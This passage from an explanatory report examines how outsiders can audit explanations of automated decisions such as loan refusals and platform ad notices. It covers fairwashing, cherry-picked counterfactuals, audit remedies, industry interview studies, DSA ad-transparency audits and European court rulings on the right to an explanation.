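tests. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 tests for all four features and 2,555 for sex and personal status, which they describe as giving 99% confidence. The formula produces those numbers for 99.9% confidence. At 99%, the examiner needs only 107 and 1,704.

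An examiner could use even fewer tests by changing the client's sex every time. Copying the sex of a randomly chosen client often leaves it unchanged, and such a test can't reveal anything. The number of tests needed also depends on how much the model discriminates, so a large number partly means that the forbidden feature seldom decides the outcome.

A regulator could therefore run these tests, but Alice couldn't send her bank a hundred loan applications. Even an organisation might have trouble doing so without the bank's cooperation. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a company can limit the number of queries or ban users who send too many, and it may recognise artificial applicants.

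### Testing the decisions instead

An examiner searches for incoherent pairs by comparing decisions, without using the explanations. Once she has found a man and a woman whom the bank treated differently for no permitted reason, she doesn't need the letters. Bordt and colleagues generalize this into an argument against relying on explanations. They argue that an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that anyone with enough access to test the explanation properly could typically learn more by testing the decisions directly.

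The earlier fairwashing example shows the advantage of this. The bank's model approved 60% of men and 40% of women. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a rule of thumb, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated, that a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. The model's ratio is 40/60, or 67%, so it fails. The misleading surrogate approved 50% of women, which gives a ratio of 83%, so an examiner who tested only the surrogate would let the bank pass.

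Comparing approval rates and looking for incoherent pairs can also give different answers. If the bank ignores race but uses postcodes that are closely related to it, changing an applicant's race on the form will never change the decision, but approval rates could still differ by race. The examiner would then have to judge whether the bank had a good reason for the gap, since groups can differ in their ability to repay.

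Testing decisions is less useful to Alice. It may show that the bank refuses too many women, but not why it refused her, or what she could do to get a loan next year. An explanation may also help an examiner decide where to look. So the argument seems right about proving discrimination, but explanations can still be useful for other purposes.

### Catching a provider that selects true explanations

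The bouncer's story about shoes is false, so some case contradicts it, but a cherry-picked counterfactual is true of the model. If the bank tells a woman that a permanent job and a slightly higher income would have got her the loan, an examiner can submit that application and see the bank approve it. To detect the cherry-picking, the examiner has to know which other explanations the bank could have sent. Hinns and colleagues studied how well an outside auditor can detect it at three levels of access.

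#### Explanations only

At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations. This could happen if rejected applicants pooled their letters or a journalist collected them. Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who knows nothing about the bank's model, method or selection rule can't tell whether an explanation has been cherry-picked. Almost any explanation could have ranked first under some combination of the three.

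If the auditor knows the selection rule, she can prove cherry-picking by finding a single better explanation, but to rule it out she would have to examine every explanation the bank could have produced.

The auditor can check more if the bank has made a claim about its model. Suppose the bank says it uses a simple scorecard, but its letters tell women that they need to earn more than €50,000 and tell men that they need to earn less. A scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each extra euro, so income can't help one group and hurt the other. The letters therefore can't all have come from such a model. Hinns and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to any class of models with limited complexity. But this check exposes only contradictions, so a bank that used a scorecard and selected carefully among its true explanations would pass.

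#### Part of the procedure

At the middle level, the auditor may have the bank's code but not the random seeds, the numbers that determine how a randomised program behaves. Or she may be able to query the model without seeing inside it. In either case, she could generate explanations herself and check whether the bank's look unusually poor. A bank that avoids mentioning gender might send explanations that change more features than necessary or lie further from the applicant.

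Hinns and colleagues tested this idea on the Adult-Income data with the counterfactual program DiCE. They varied the model's seed 50 times and the explanations' seed 50 times, and ran the program both with and without allowing changes to sensitive features such as sex. This gave 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. The restricted run changed fewer features in 25 of the 100 pairs, although it should have changed more in almost every pair if avoiding sensitive features made explanations worse.

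This happens because the program replaces one feature at random with a value from another person in the data, then two features, and so on, until a change reverses the decision. If it is not allowed to change sex or marital status, it wastes fewer attempts on changes that don't reverse the decision, and may find a short explanation sooner. Selection can therefore improve an explanation's quality score. The choice of seed often mattered as much as the restriction, and switching to another version of DiCE mattered even more, so the selected explanations fell well within the normal range.

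These results come from one main dataset and one family of programs, and they concern measures of quality. An auditor could also count how often each feature appears in the explanations. If sex never appears in 500 of the bank's explanations but appears regularly in those she generates herself, something is keeping it out. The bank could reasonably answer that it has a policy against advice nobody can follow, but she would then know about the policy and could ask what information it keeps from applicants.

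#### The full procedure

At the highest level, the bank gives the auditor its model, code, seeds and selection rule, so she can rerun everything. In one test, a provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person and claimed to choose the one closest to that person, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor examined ten people and found that the provider's explanations weren't always the closest counterfactuals.

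In the next test, the provider behaved the same way but claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Many explanations change the same number of features, so the provider could usually find a harmless one among those with the fewest changes. When the auditor checked the explanations for 100 people, eight broke the stated rule.

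The size of an audit therefore matters a great deal. If 8% of cases would expose the provider, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of seeing none of them. If she checks 50, the chance falls to under 2%.

But a larger sample doesn't help if the bank chose its seeds or its rule after looking at the results. It might try a thousand seeds, keep the ten that never mention sex, and present those ten as its complete procedure. The auditor could reproduce every explanation and find that each ranked first. This would confirm that the letters match the procedure the bank described, but not that the bank disclosed everything it tried.

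### Remedies and their limits

Since an auditor can't reliably detect selection afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend removing the provider's choices beforehand. Each sector would agree on a standard for its models, explanation methods and selection rules. For example, a regulator could require every lender to send the nearest counterfactual according to one published formula. A lender could then no longer look at the possible counterfactuals before announcing a rule that favours the one it prefers.

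Such a standard should limit a program's search by the number of steps rather than by time, because a faster computer searches further in a minute and may return a different explanation. It should also fix the seeds in advance, or combine results from several seeds. If the bank has to publish its seeds before applications arrive, it can't look for one that gives a convenient answer about Alice.

A standard still leaves the bank free to choose or adjust its model, unless it also covers those decisions. The standard could also be a bad one. A rule against mentioning gender, for example, would hide the same evidence of discrimination from every applicant in the country, though the public could at least see the rule and argue about it.

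A more modest remedy is to make runs reproducible. The bank keeps its code, data and seeds so that an auditor can regenerate Alice's letter. The auditor can then catch invented explanations and careless mistakes, which makes it risky for the bank to claim one rule while using another. Reproducibility doesn't reveal runs the bank discarded, so it works best when the bank also has to fix its seeds in advance.

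Directly readable models let an outsider check more, provided the outsider can see them. An auditor who has the scorecard can work out every combination of changes that would have got Alice the loan, and compare the list with what the bank told her. Readability doesn't help if the model stays secret. Le Merrer and Trédan demonstrated their attack on decision trees, which are among the most readable models. Hinns and colleagues add that retail banks often keep to simple scorecards because these are robust, readable and easy to govern, but that this is largely institutional practice rather than a legal requirement.

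Cryptography can be used to check a model without seeing it. Le Merrer and Trédan called for research on this, and *ExpProof* (2025) develops cryptographic proofs for versions of LIME. The bank first publishes a commitment, a code computed from its model that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if the bank changed it. With each letter, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone with the right software can use to confirm that the stated method, applied to the committed model and Alice's details, produced this explanation.

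This would prevent the bouncer's trick, because the bank couldn't invent a new model for each applicant. It would also weaken the argument that trade secrets rule out independent checks. The proof has to cover the decision as well as the explanation, or the bank could commit to a respectable model and decide with another. It also has to cover the random numbers, or the bank could rerun the explanation method until it got a result it preferred.

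Even a perfect proof does not constrain the provider's earlier choices. The bank can choose LIME because it never ranks gender first, then prove that it ran LIME correctly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor regulation can fully align the interests of someone who deploys an unreadable model with the public good. They argue that if society will not allow any such discretion, it must forbid these models and require readable or otherwise constrained ones. A ban seems excessive for film recommendations but is a serious option for bail decisions.

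### The interests of external explainers

All these remedies need someone to write the standard, rerun the code or check the proof. But an explainer from outside the bank has interests too.

Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed proposals for who should certify AI. Some researchers favour commercial auditors because they have the necessary experience and don't profit directly from the systems they certify. Others would let companies certify themselves, arguing that outsiders often lack expertise and can't keep up with the technology. Many favour the government, sometimes in partnership with industry because the government has limited resources.

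A commercial auditor profits from being hired, even though it may not profit from the bank's model. Blösser and Weihrauch expect that certification will often be voluntary for lower-risk systems, with companies free to choose who certifies them. A strict auditor could then lose customers to a lenient one. Repeated dealings can keep a provider honest towards its customers, but here they work against Alice, because the bank pays the auditor and may hire it every year. The auditor's reputation is some protection, as long as the public eventually learns which certified systems went wrong.

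Other outsiders have different incentives. A researcher or journalist gains more from reporting a scandal than from finding that a bank behaved well, and a regulator that has approved a system may be slow to admit that it missed something. These biases don't all favor the same conclusion, so several independent outsiders are more reliable than any one of them.

Control over access also gives the provider power over its auditors. If the bank can decide who sees its code, it can invite auditors it expects to be friendly and limit what they see. It can then advertise their approval, and Alice can't tell whether they reran the whole procedure or only read a sample of letters. A certificate would be more useful to her if it stated who paid for the audit, how much access the auditor had and how many cases the auditor checked. An examiner with a legal right to the model, the code and the records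 of earlier runs would depend much less on the bank's goodwill.

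## Explanations in use: who receives them and how accurate they are

Alice's letter is less typical than it looks. Organisations first used explanation methods mostly to explain models to their own engineers. Ordinary people most often see explanations from online platforms, which tell them why they are seeing an advertisement or a video. Outsiders have found ways to check the accuracy of some of these explanations.

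### Engineers first

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists at firms that did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how organisations were using them. The most common recipients of explanations were machine-learning engineers, who wanted to debug their models and check whether the models relied on sensible features.

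The study lists eight examples of explanations in use. In five, the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to the people the decisions were about. One model, which dealt with access to Medicare, the American public health insurance, produced counterfactual explanations. These would suit someone who had just been turned down, but they went to engineers.

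Debugging is a cooperative use of explanations, and Alice benefits if the bank's engineers find a fault before the model assesses her. But she can't contest a refusal with an explanation she never sees. The interviewees gave several reasons why explanations stayed inside the organisation:

- Explanations often disagreed with the organisation's own experts, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Some organisations had an expert check each explanation before users saw it.
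- Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and software struggled to find counterfactuals that could happen in real life.
- Some explanations risked revealing private information from the training data.
- Many organisations had not worked out what they wanted an explanation for. One researcher said that senior managers promoted explainability strongly, but it sometimes became a box to tick.

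None of these reasons is a wish to mislead anyone, although people would be unlikely to admit such a wish to an interviewer. The first reason is still a problem for users, because an organisation that withholds explanations that look wrong to its experts will withhold them in many of the cases where the model itself is wrong.

In 2017, Miller and two colleagues complained that researchers in explainable AI were building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would use them. Their complaint was about design, whereas Bhatt and colleagues studied who received the explanations. Design affects who receives an explanation, because one that only specialists can understand will end up with specialists, even at a company that would be glad to share it.

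Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people, mainly in manufacturing and related industries, for *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, and found that most explanation methods still served data scientists evaluating a model. All six researchers worked at Siemens, which builds AI systems. Their interviewees also described explainability as a way to stand out from competitors, because business customers had learned more about AI and expected more from it. That gives a provider a reason to explain its system to the company that buys it, but not necessarily to the people it is used on.

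### Regulators, colleagues and one line for the customer

Finance is closer to Alice's case. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. A manager at an AI vendor told them explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said a system without it would not get approval. An executive in a market with weaker rules said people rarely asked him how his models worked.

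These answers suggest that firms explain their systems to whoever can stop them from using them. A regulator can do that and Alice can't.

Even inside a bank, the people who need an explanation may not understand it. One developer built a credit model that used data such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or visited a cash machine. His business colleagues could not read the SHAP charts because they were used to the coefficients of simpler models, so he sorted the features by hand according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. Other firms use language models to turn SHAP values into sentences. One interviewee warned that these sentences may have little to do with what went into the model, so someone has to keep checking them.

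Customers get the least detailed explanations. The interviewee who certifies systems gave "no, because your balance is too low" as a typical explanation for an end user, with more technical versions for auditors and developers. Miller's survey of the social sciences found that people often want a short answer. But customers who want more detail usually can't ask for a more technical version, as auditors can. Evite and colleagues interviewed staff rather than customers, so we don't know how many customers would have liked to ask.

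*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and broadest overview, reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies, the latest from August 2025. Before 2022, staff mostly improvised when they had to explain a model. Studies since 2023 describe formal requirements, internal audits and employees whose job includes designing explanations. Some companies now adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight the features that matter most to a particular audience. This is considerate to the audience, but it also gives the company another chance to choose the features that suit its own interests.

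Companies also consult users more often than they used to. They usually do so through user experience researchers and late in development, when the main features are already fixed. Users can then report that an explanation is confusing, but they have little say in what it explains.

Even engineers, whom explanations serve best, don't always benefit from them. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and talked themselves into accepting suspicious behaviour by a model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar misreadings.

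Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but the review includes findings that are unfavorable to the industry. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. A greater weakness is that the evidence comes largely from employees describing their own employers. Interviews were the main method, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The studies show that explanation has become a regular part of the job, but they don't establish how many explanations reach decision subjects or whether those explanations are true.

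### How outsiders test a platform's explanations

Online platforms offer the public explanations of what they show. Facebook introduced a notice called "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014, and Google and Twitter, now X, followed. TikTok later added a similar tool for videos. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes TikTok's announcement that the tool is meant to help people understand why they were shown a particular video.

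An outsider normally can't check such a notice, because she doesn't know the real reason. She can get around this by buying an advertisement:

1. She chooses whom the advertisement should reach, for example people interested in both video games and photography.
2. She pays the platform to show it to volunteers who have installed a browser extension that records advertisements and their notices.
3. She compares the notices with the choices she made.

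Or she can run a scripted account, which a program operates according to fixed instructions. She then knows everything the account has done, so a notice that mentions any other activity must be wrong.

Both methods are cheaper and easier than testing a bank. Le Merrer and Trédan's examiner needed more than a hundred artificial loan applications, while almost anyone can open an account or buy an advertisement. But the researcher still knows only part of why a user sees an advertisement. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues divide the process into three stages. The platform infers what each user is like, the advertiser selects an audience, and the platform then runs an auction to decide which advertisements each user sees. Someone who buys an advertisement knows the truth about only the second stage.

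### One reason out of several on Facebook

For their 2018 study, Andreou and colleagues recruited 35 Facebook users, mostly co-workers and family, and ran 135 campaigns with harmless advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. They bid about three times what Facebook suggested to make sure the advertisements were delivered, but only 96 of the campaigns reached a volunteer.

Facebook's ad notices usually had two parts. The first stated one reason as fact ("One reason you're seeing this ad is…"), and the second gave other criteria the advertiser might have used, such as age and location.

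In 79 of the campaigns, the researchers required people to have two or three specific attributes. The first part of the notice never mentioned more than one of them. Andreou, in *Auditing, Measuring, and Bringing Transparency to Targeted Advertising Ecosystems*, gives the example of a campaign for people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, where the notice mentioned only instant messaging.

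When an ad targeted two attributes of the same type, the notice gave the more common one in all 52 explanations the researchers collected. For an ad aimed at people interested in video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the notice mentioned video games. When the types differed, demographic facts took priority, followed by interests, the advertiser's own list of contacts, and then behaviour.

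Facebook therefore seems to have had a fixed rule, so this was probably not cherry-picking as Hinns and colleagues define it. But the rule served users poorly. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have the other, the rare one explains far better why a particular person saw the advertisement. The rule also mentioned behaviour last, although earlier research had found that people often consider it more sensitive than demographic facts.

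Andreou and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could exploit this to hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one, such as access to Facebook from any mobile device, which two billion people had. Under the order the researchers found, this addition would hide only another behaviour. To hide an interest, the advertiser would need to add a more popular interest or a demographic attribute, which are also easy to find.

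The notices also gave reasons the advertiser had never set. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every notice said the advertiser might want to reach people in or near a certain place, which was always where the user was at the time. The researchers call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook had written only that there "may" be such a reason, and they do not believe Facebook did it on purpose.

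Two other omissions matter more. When the researchers used an attribute that Facebook had bought from Acxiom, a company that collects and sells personal data, the notice named Acxiom but not the attribute, so the user could not tell whether the advertiser had picked her for her income or for her taste in cars. At the time, 45% of the attributes on Facebook's standard American list came from such companies. In three campaigns, the researchers excluded people with a certain attribute, and the notices didn't mention the exclusion.

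Advertising most resembles Alice's problem when it excludes people. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by race from seeing housing advertisements. Anyone a landlord excluded never saw the advertisement, and so got no notice either. People who saw the advertisement could get a notice, but the notices did not disclose that others had been excluded.

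With 35 volunteers, the study can't show how often Facebook's notices were incomplete, but a single campaign with a missing attribute is enough to show that they could be. The rule about common attributes is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from a few dozen campaigns. In Facebook's favour, when the researchers liked 22 pages on a new account, Facebook inferred 27 interests and correctly attributed all of them to likes.

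### Comments that nobody made on TikTok

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) found in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* that some of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations were false, not just incomplete. They ran scripted accounts, collected the videos TikTok recommended, and compared the reasons TikTok gave with what each account had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented.

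A real user can sometimes catch this kind of mistake, since she knows whether she comments on videos. But mainly people who never comment would notice it, because the false reason would seem plausible to someone who comments now and then.

TikTok's notices also always included general reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may well be true, but they apply to everyone in the country, so they don't explain why a user got this video and her neighbour got another.

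The 34% comes from an automated account, so it isn't an error rate for TikTok's users in general. People who comment a lot would get the same reason, and it would often be correct. But the result does show that TikTok either wasn't deriving this reason from the account's comment history or was doing so very badly.

### Four platforms under the Digital Services Act

Since February 2024, explanations of advertisements have been a legal duty in the European Union. The Digital Services Act has two articles on the subject:

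- Article 26 covers what users see. A platform has to give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see an advertisement, and users must be able to reach it directly from the advertisement.
- Article 39 covers what the public sees. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU have to keep a searchable repository of advertisements until at least a year after they last ran. It must include the main parameters for choosing the audience, including any that the advertiser used to exclude people. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate and complete.

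The two duties suit different recipients. A user wants to know why she saw one advertisement, while a researcher or regulator wants to know how an advertiser or platform treats everyone. The two disclosures can also be checked against each other.

In *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues did this for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. They used 48,511 notices from users in Germany who had installed the browser extension Who Targets Me. Facebook accounts for 38,011 of the notices, some dating back to 2017, and the other platforms for 3,500 each. To compare platforms, the researchers used 3,500 notices from each, all from September 2024 to March 2025.

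They sorted the explanations by whether each one gave specific values, such as "aged 18–24" rather than "your age", whether it stated where the data came from, and whom it presented as having made the choice.

| Share of explanations that… | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gave specific values | 98.6% | 99.6% | 1.1% | 76.8% |
| stated the source of the data | 84.3% | 72% | about 15% | about 15% |
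| attributed the choice to the platform's own systems | – | 33% | 11% | 0% |

Facebook's figure for sources covers only the 52% of its explanations that the researchers could match to a source. The last row of the table has no figure for Facebook, but Facebook's notices, like Instagram's, separate what the advertiser chose from what the platform inferred.

Instagram did best overall and YouTube worst. A typical YouTube notice mentions "your activity" or "Google's estimation of your interests", and sometimes includes several versions of the same phrase. X was fairly specific, but 89% of its explanations attributed the choice to the advertiser, and none mentioned X's own algorithms.

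A specific explanation can still tell the user very little. About 89% of the explanations on Facebook concerned age and similar facts, or time and place. These are easy to state precisely, but a woman in Berlin learns almost nothing from hearing that an advertiser wanted to reach adults in Germany. The high scores for Facebook and Instagram therefore show that the notices were concrete, but not that they gave the most important reason.

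Benzaamia and colleagues tested the accuracy of YouTube's explanations for advertisements with four new profiles. One was not logged in, one had personalised advertising switched off, one had it on but search history off, and one had both on. All four ran the same searches, such as "Rent a car". Across 60 searches, the same 11 advertisements reached all four profiles. The explanations for the profile with both settings on consistently included "search terms" as a reason. Those for the other three cited only the time of day and general location.

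The researchers conclude that YouTube used the search for everyone but disclosed it only to some. This is the most likely interpretation, since all four profiles had just typed the same words. But the researchers had not bought the advertisements, so they didn't know what the advertisers had asked for. A campaign might have reached one profile through its search and another through its location. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the omission is awkward because it affected people who had switched off personalisation or search history, and they might especially want to know whether their searches still had an effect.

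Between 2017 and 2019, Facebook's notices gave plain facts that the advertiser had selected, such as an age range or an interest. Facebook's 2023 redesign distinguished more clearly between the advertiser's choices and the platform's inferences, but it replaced details such as a user's employer with broad topics. The redesign came as the new law was arriving, though that doesn't prove the law caused it. Advertisers were also leaving more of the targeting to the platforms' algorithms. If an advertiser selects only a country and leaves the rest to an algorithm, a complete list of the advertiser's choices will be accurate but contain almost no information.

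### What the public repositories leave out

The repositories differ even more than the notices. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes only the age, gender and location that an advertiser chose. Google names up to five broad categories and gives no values. X publishes detailed lists without labels, so a reader who finds "computer games" can't tell whether it was an interest, a topic or a keyword.

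All three attribute every choice to the advertiser. Benzaamia and colleagues tested this by buying an advertisement on YouTube. They selected France as the location, left everything else open and let Google optimise the audience. Google's repository then listed location, demographic information and "contextual signals" as the advertiser's choices. Either Google's algorithm had added the last two, or nobody had used them. The listing was wrong in both cases, though this was a single campaign.

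The researchers wanted to repeat the test on X, but the company spent months verifying them as an advertiser and had not approved them by the end of the study. Buying advertisements is an easy way to audit a platform, though it works only if the platform agrees to sell them.

They then looked up individual advertisements to see whether the repository contained the reasons that users had seen. On Google, 46.5% of these reasons were missing, and on X 28.9%. The table shows which ones.

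| Reason in the user's notice | Missing from Google's repository | Missing from X's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0% | 0% |
| Age and other demographic facts | – | 0.4% |
| Time of day | 100% | – |
| Interests and behaviour | 42% | 68% |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | – | 68% |
| Advertiser's own customer data | 0% (one case) | 93% |
| Resemblance to other people, such as existing customers | 100% | 99% |
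| All reasons | 46.5% | 28.9% |

Google's total share of missing reasons is higher than X's only because its repository has no field for the time of day, a trivial item that accounts for 131 of its 205 missing reasons. Without that item, Google's share falls to 24%. X's total is misleadingly low because two thirds of the reasons it gave users were locations or demographic facts, which it almost always recorded. It did not record 88% of the reasons in the lower part of the table, the four kinds that depend on what a person has done or who they resemble.

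Meta's repository always matched its notices on age and gender, and was sometimes more detailed on location. It has no field for anything else. Counted in the same way, about 28% of the reasons that Meta's users saw were missing from the repository.

These percentages are rough because the researchers could match only 189 advertisements on Google and 1,458 on X, and these may not be typical. On X they also had to guess what each unlabelled entry meant. For example, they assumed that account names meant the advertiser wanted people similar to those accounts' followers. A wrong guess would make a reason look missing, but misclassification is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 90%. Some explanations also contradicted the repository. One user was told that she was seeing an advertisement because of her interest in data centres, while the repository listed "laptop computers" and "desktop".

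When a notice and a repository disagree, the comparison doesn't reveal which is wrong. Benzaamia and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter legally, since either error would breach one of the two articles, but this is their reading and not a regulator's decision. Article 26 requires only the "main" parameters, so a platform could argue that it may leave out minor ones, though it would be harder to argue that a customer list uploaded by an advertiser was minor.

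### Interest, engineering or brevity

These errors may occur because platforms write explanations to suit themselves, but an explanation can also be wrong because the system is hard to explain or the notice has to be short. An audit compares the explanation with the facts, so it can find an error without showing which of these caused it.

Brevity is a good reason to give one attribute instead of three, but it doesn't explain why Facebook gave the most common one, since "photography" takes up no more room than "video games". It also doesn't explain why YouTube sometimes used its limited space to repeat itself. A public repository has no such space limit, so brevity doesn't justify omissions there.

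Some of the errors look like engineering mistakes. TikTok gains little by telling people that they have written comments when they haven't, and it risks looking foolish, so a careless template seems more likely than an intent to mislead. Facebook's invented locations look similar, as if the software filled an empty field with the user's own location. Automated targeting is harder to explain. When a model predicts from hundreds of signals that someone will click, the platform, like Alice's bank, has to choose which reasons to include in any short list.

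Other errors happen to suit the platform. When X and the three repositories attribute the targeting to advertisers, they draw attention away from the platforms' own algorithms, which may matter if the targeting is discriminatory. By not mentioning search terms, YouTube would avoid awkward questions from users who had turned personalisation off. This pattern is only weak evidence of self-interest, because Google does mention its own estimates of a user's interests in its notices, and Instagram discloses when Meta's systems made an inference.

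In one case, we know that an omission was deliberate because the company said so. Facebook's advertising preferences page, which showed users what the company had inferred about them, left out everything that came from data brokers such as Acxiom. According to Andreou and colleagues, a Facebook representative said this was because Facebook had not collected the data itself. The audit had shown that the information was missing but not whether this was deliberate, and we have only the company's word for the reason.

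Self-interest can also affect, less visibly, which errors a company repairs. If a fault in the notices made users click on fewer advertisements, the company would probably detect it within days. A fault that made the notices less informative would not reduce its revenue, so it could remain for years without anyone intending to deceive users. To find out whether this happens, an examiner would need internal records that show when staff learned of an error and what they did about it.

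The user is misinformed whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. A missing field is easy to add once a regulator specifies the format. If the notice is too short, the platform can put the full list one click away. If the platform benefits from the error, someone outside it has to keep checking. Old audits aren't enough because platforms redesign their notices, and the rule that Andreou and colleagues found in 2018 may no longer apply.

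Outsiders can also write explanations. Andreou and colleagues built AdAnalyst, a tool that collects advertisements from volunteers and shows each user how the same advertisement reached others. If everyone who saw a loan advertisement had recently moved house, a user can guess at a reason that the platform left out. The researchers are external explainers with no commercial interest. But they only have data from people who install the tool, and they have to infer targeting details that the platform could look up.

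## Court rulings and legislation: what providers must explain

A court can order a company to hand over facts that outside researchers would otherwise have to infer. The parties to a lawsuit also have to say what they want and why, which makes the conflict over explanations unusually easy to see. These disputes aren't typical, though, because most people who are refused a loan never sue.

### What European data protection law gives a decision subject

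Two articles of the GDPR matter most to someone like Alice:

- **Article 22** protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision.
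- **Article 15** lets people see the data a company holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in the preamble, and *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the long academic dispute over whether the right existed.

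Article 22 also leaves a gap when a loan officer really decides Alice's case and uses the score as one consideration. The decision then isn't fully automated, so the bank doesn't have to explain the "logic involved" to her.

Credit agencies tried to use a similar gap by claiming that they only calculate scores and that the lender decides whether to refuse a customer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the German agency Schufa, holding that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender's action depends heavily on it. Otherwise, as Blasek (2025) notes, people would lose legal protection whenever a third company was involved.

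### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to disclose nothing further. It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy.

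In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, or at the very least had not justified its silence. The agency still told her nothing new. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the agency had done enough. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
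- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Austrian court asked the EU court whether the law required all this.

The EU court confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The agency can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

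The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. They seem to rule out the bouncer's trick of explaining a substitute model, and probably also a surrogate that matches 98% of decisions but reaches them differently. They do much less to stop a provider from choosing which true explanation to give, because the court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual, and a provider usually has many true counterfactuals available.

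The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Staff at data protection authorities have a legal duty of confidentiality. The company can therefore still protect its secrets, but it no longer decides alone what counts as one. This is a considerable change from 2014, when, according to Blasek, a German ruling treated a score's formula and weights as trade secrets.

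CK asked, in effect, to be able to check the explanation herself. The court gave that job largely to authorities and judges, who can see other people's data and the company's secrets. This is sensible if they do check. But the EU ruling came more than five years after CK had won her first case, and few people would pursue a case that long over a phone contract.

### An explanation that explained nothing

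Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the new requirements. The authority later applied them in its decision *Datenschutzbeschwerde* (2025).

In October 2023, a man used a service to sign up with an energy supplier. Within one minute he received a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier had automatically requested his score from the credit agency KSV1870, for which lower scores were better. The man said his score was 403, and the supplier appears to have refused anyone with 400 or more.

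The supplier referred him to the agency for an explanation. The agency said that it only provided information and that the supplier had made the decision. The agency also argued that its calculation was a trade secret and that he was entitled to know only the principle behind it.

The agency had sent him a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. The agency had also explained that unpaid bills lower a person's credit standing and that owning property raises it, which everybody knows. He could not use any of this to check his data or challenge the result.

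The authority gave both companies four weeks to tell him which data had gone into the score, which mathematical and statistical principles it was based on, and how each input had affected the result. A timely appeal by the companies would normally suspend the order.

The authority accepted that the supplier could decide automatically, because the supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and checking even 6,000 by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. The supplier still had to explain its decisions. The agency had no contract with the man and no other exception to rely on, so the authority found its scoring unlawful in his case.

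In January 2024, before the authority ruled, the supplier offered the man a different tariff, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. When he later threatened to sue over incorrect data, the agency reviewed his score by hand and improved it, also before the ruling.

### Who has to prove that the score mattered

The quick refusal helped the man, because no human could have reviewed his application in a minute. Other people have found it harder to show that a score decided their case, and higher courts have made this a condition of the right to an explanation.

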